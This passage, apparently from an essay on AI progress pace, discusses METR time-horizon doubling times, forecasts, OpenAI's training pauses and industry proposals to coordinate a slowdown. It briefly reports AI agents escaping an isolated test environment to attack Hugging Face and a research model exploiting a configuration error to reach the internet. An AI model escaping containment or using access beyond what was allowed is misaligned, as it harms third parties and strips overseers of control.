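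METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that figure. If this is right, the main cause was a new tool. A shared belief about the pace would have slowed progress, because several informed observers had expected a smaller speed-up. Zvi mentions that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

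### A published pace that did not hold

METR's time horizon offers a more direct test, because METR published a specific doubling time that others widely repeated. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred software tasks. One of them, making a program run faster on graphics chips, takes a specialist about eight hours. A model that completes tasks of that length half the time has a 50 percent time horizon of eight hours.

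METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person t hours is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where h is the 50 percent horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is then h × 0.25^(1/b). As long as b stays the same, it is a fixed fraction of h, and both horizons double at the same rate.

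*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, March 2025) reported that the 50 percent horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Later estimates are shorter. In January 2026, using a revised set of tasks, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80 percent horizon.

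| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 4.2 months | 7.2-fold | 52-fold |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 295-fold |

The doubling time fell well below the published seven months, though it should have stayed near that figure if companies had anchored their plans on it. METR's January 2026 table gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released just before METR's paper, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. Doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of about 146 minutes. METR later found a fault in its method that had raised recent values by up to a quarter, but lowering the Opus 4.5 figure to 256 minutes still gives a doubling time of 4.3 months.

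Forecasters who anchored on the trend underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she had raised her estimate to allow for a possible speed-up. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative because METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

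That one measurement proves little by itself. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. A seven-month doubling time would have predicted a horizon of about 6.4 hours for Opus 4.6, which is inside the interval. METR regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

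The doubling time is more dependable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying all the values by the same number raises or lowers the line without changing its slope. An error of 10 percent is too small to explain the difference between a doubling time of seven months and one of four. METR may have hired stronger people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

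A defender of the self-fulfilling account could reply that companies might have anchored on a different figure, since METR had already noted in its original paper that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024. Companies might also treat a published pace as a minimum and speed up whenever they can, which the test can't rule out. But they stayed well above the pace being tested, so it could never have made them work harder. The supercomputer designers whom MacKenzie interviewed aimed for the expected speed and no more, but nothing similar seems to have held AI developers back.

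*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the speed-up to a more ordinary cause that fits the timing, a rapid rise in spending on reinforcement learning. Companies could increase that spending quickly while it was a small share of their compute, and the post predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027 once it is a large share. Moore reasoned similarly in 1975, when he forecast a slower pace because one source of growth was nearly used up.

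In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes that METR's trend describes real work. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. Four months is a short period, and a company's tasks may become harder as staff learn to delegate more. If Naam is right, though, the pace outsiders repeat is faster than the one the companies see in their own work.

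### Whether laboratories plan by these measures

OpenAI comes closest to planning by a time horizon, because it defined its research intern by how long a person would need for the same tasks. Its deadline also roughly matched the faster trend, in which the horizon doubles every four months. Opus 4.5, released about a month after OpenAI announced the goal, had a horizon of about five hours. At that rate, the horizon would reach 28 hours, or three and a half working days, after ten months. OpenAI could have picked its date by extending the trend, or it could have judged from its own research what was feasible. Either way, the industry was likely to reach the goal at its existing pace, so reaching it is poor evidence that the goal sped anything up.

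Anthropic tracks its own version of Epoch AI's index, but it also uses the pace of progress as a warning sign in its safety policy. Zvi quotes Cotra's view that METR's findings put the company past a threshold in that policy called "dramatic acceleration". This threshold is meant to prompt more caution as progress speeds up, whereas a firm trying to keep progress on a trend line would welcome a faster pace when it was behind schedule.

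There seems to be no public evidence that either company sets budgets or release dates to keep METR's time horizon doubling at a particular rate. Showing that the trend is target-driven would require evidence that a company noticed it was falling behind the trend and shifted staff or chips to catch up.

### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026 AI companies began to discuss a shared plan to go more slowly, the reverse of a chip roadmap. The immediate cause was an accident during a security test in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the system it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*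 that the company moved resources to safety.

On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted where staff could run the model. Over the next week, the computing power its researchers used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 percent. Use for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent as researchers shifted to other models.

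OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days by the company's count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

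AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses whether progress after such a pause returns to its previous trend, like a trend-reverting series, or stays behind it, like a random walk with drift. It predicts an outcome somewhere in between. OpenAI's researchers kept working on other models, so some catching up is likely.

Trend data can't answer the question for 2026. The two pauses totaled about 25 days. If OpenAI made up none of that time and its time horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, the horizon would be about 13 percent shorter than without the pauses. An estimate that ranges from 5.3 to 66 hours is too imprecise to detect a difference that small.

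### A shared plan to slow down

By the end of July, AI company employees had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean controlling when companies in one or more countries develop AI above a specified level of capability. A copy of the signatures saved on 28 July lists 1,134 people from AI companies, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

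The signatories had not agreed on a speed. In a debate collected in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy writer Dean Ball said that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Another participant did not know how to measure a speed limit. Chipmakers, by contrast, could share a timetable because a fourfold increase in memory every three years meant the same thing to everyone.

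*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes that companies leave more time between major releases, which outsiders could verify from the release dates without seeing any secrets. But Anthropic finished training three models in about four months without releasing them. A rule about releases could slow the public trend while research inside the companies continued at full speed, and they could use their unreleased models to build the next ones.

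In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that AI was speeding up its own development faster than safety research could follow, and cited the Hugging Face attack as a sign that existing safeguards were inadequate. He did not ask for a halt. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes three escalating steps: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with access much like an employee's, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Amodei thought regulating every leading American company would work best because it would also cover those that refused to cooperate.

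The evaluators matter because promises to slow down are easy to break. In the earlier example of two memory makers, slowing down was the best choice for either one only if it was at least 75 percent sure that the other would do the same. If a company has three competitors, and any one of them could hurt it as much by hurrying, it needs to be about 91 percent sure of each. A company that secretly plans to hurry earns more if its competitors slow down, so it has a reason to make a false promise. Chip suppliers had no such reason and could coordinate by publishing dates, but companies trying to slow one another down need evaluators to check that each keeps its promise.

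A pacing agreement would also have to keep AI developers from treating each date as something to beat, as firms did with the chip roadmaps in the 1990s.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Huang and President Trump opposed a slowdown. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes agreement between the main laboratories as rare, but notes that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

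Critics questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that heavy rules would shut out new companies. It also questioned METR's independence, because a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which has helped fund METR, now works at Anthropic. A leading company does gain if everyone keeps their current position, but the danger it describes may still be real.

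METR's study gives little sign that the essay slowed Anthropic. In October, the company was still progressing at about twice its old rate. But Anthropic had begun some of the work behind that progress before September, so a later slowdown would not yet have shown.

### Competitors who agree to do less

A 1984 law let chipmakers plan research together and was later extended to cover joint production. According to Holland & Knight, it gives AI companies only partial protection from antitrust law. Chipmakers were coordinating to produce better chips sooner, but an agreement to slow down looks more like a promise between competitors to produce less, which antitrust law treats far more harshly. *Coordinated Pausing*, a pre-2026 proposal for developers to stop work together when a model fails a safety test, named antitrust law as an obstacle.

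Amodei's essay asked for a narrow waiver to let companies hold certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat the essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the slower pace may have harmed paying subscribers.

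As with Moore's interviews, public statements can show that executives endorsed a pace, but not that their companies then changed theirs. A court may still find an agreement unlawful without determining exactly how much progress it prevented.

Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 19 November. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and shared warnings about threats lawful under the rule of reason, the standard that also protected joint chip research. It thinks the same standard would be a weak defence for a pact to slow innovation. Two former antitrust officials, Álvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Kanter, also say that companies don't need an exemption to cooperate on safety.

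The companies nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration likened the request to an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed other ways to structure talks about safety.

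CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation on 29 September, and that the companies met officials on 3 December to set dates. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The timetable is joint and public, like the chip roadmaps, but it covers safety controls and leaves each company free to decide when to train its next model.
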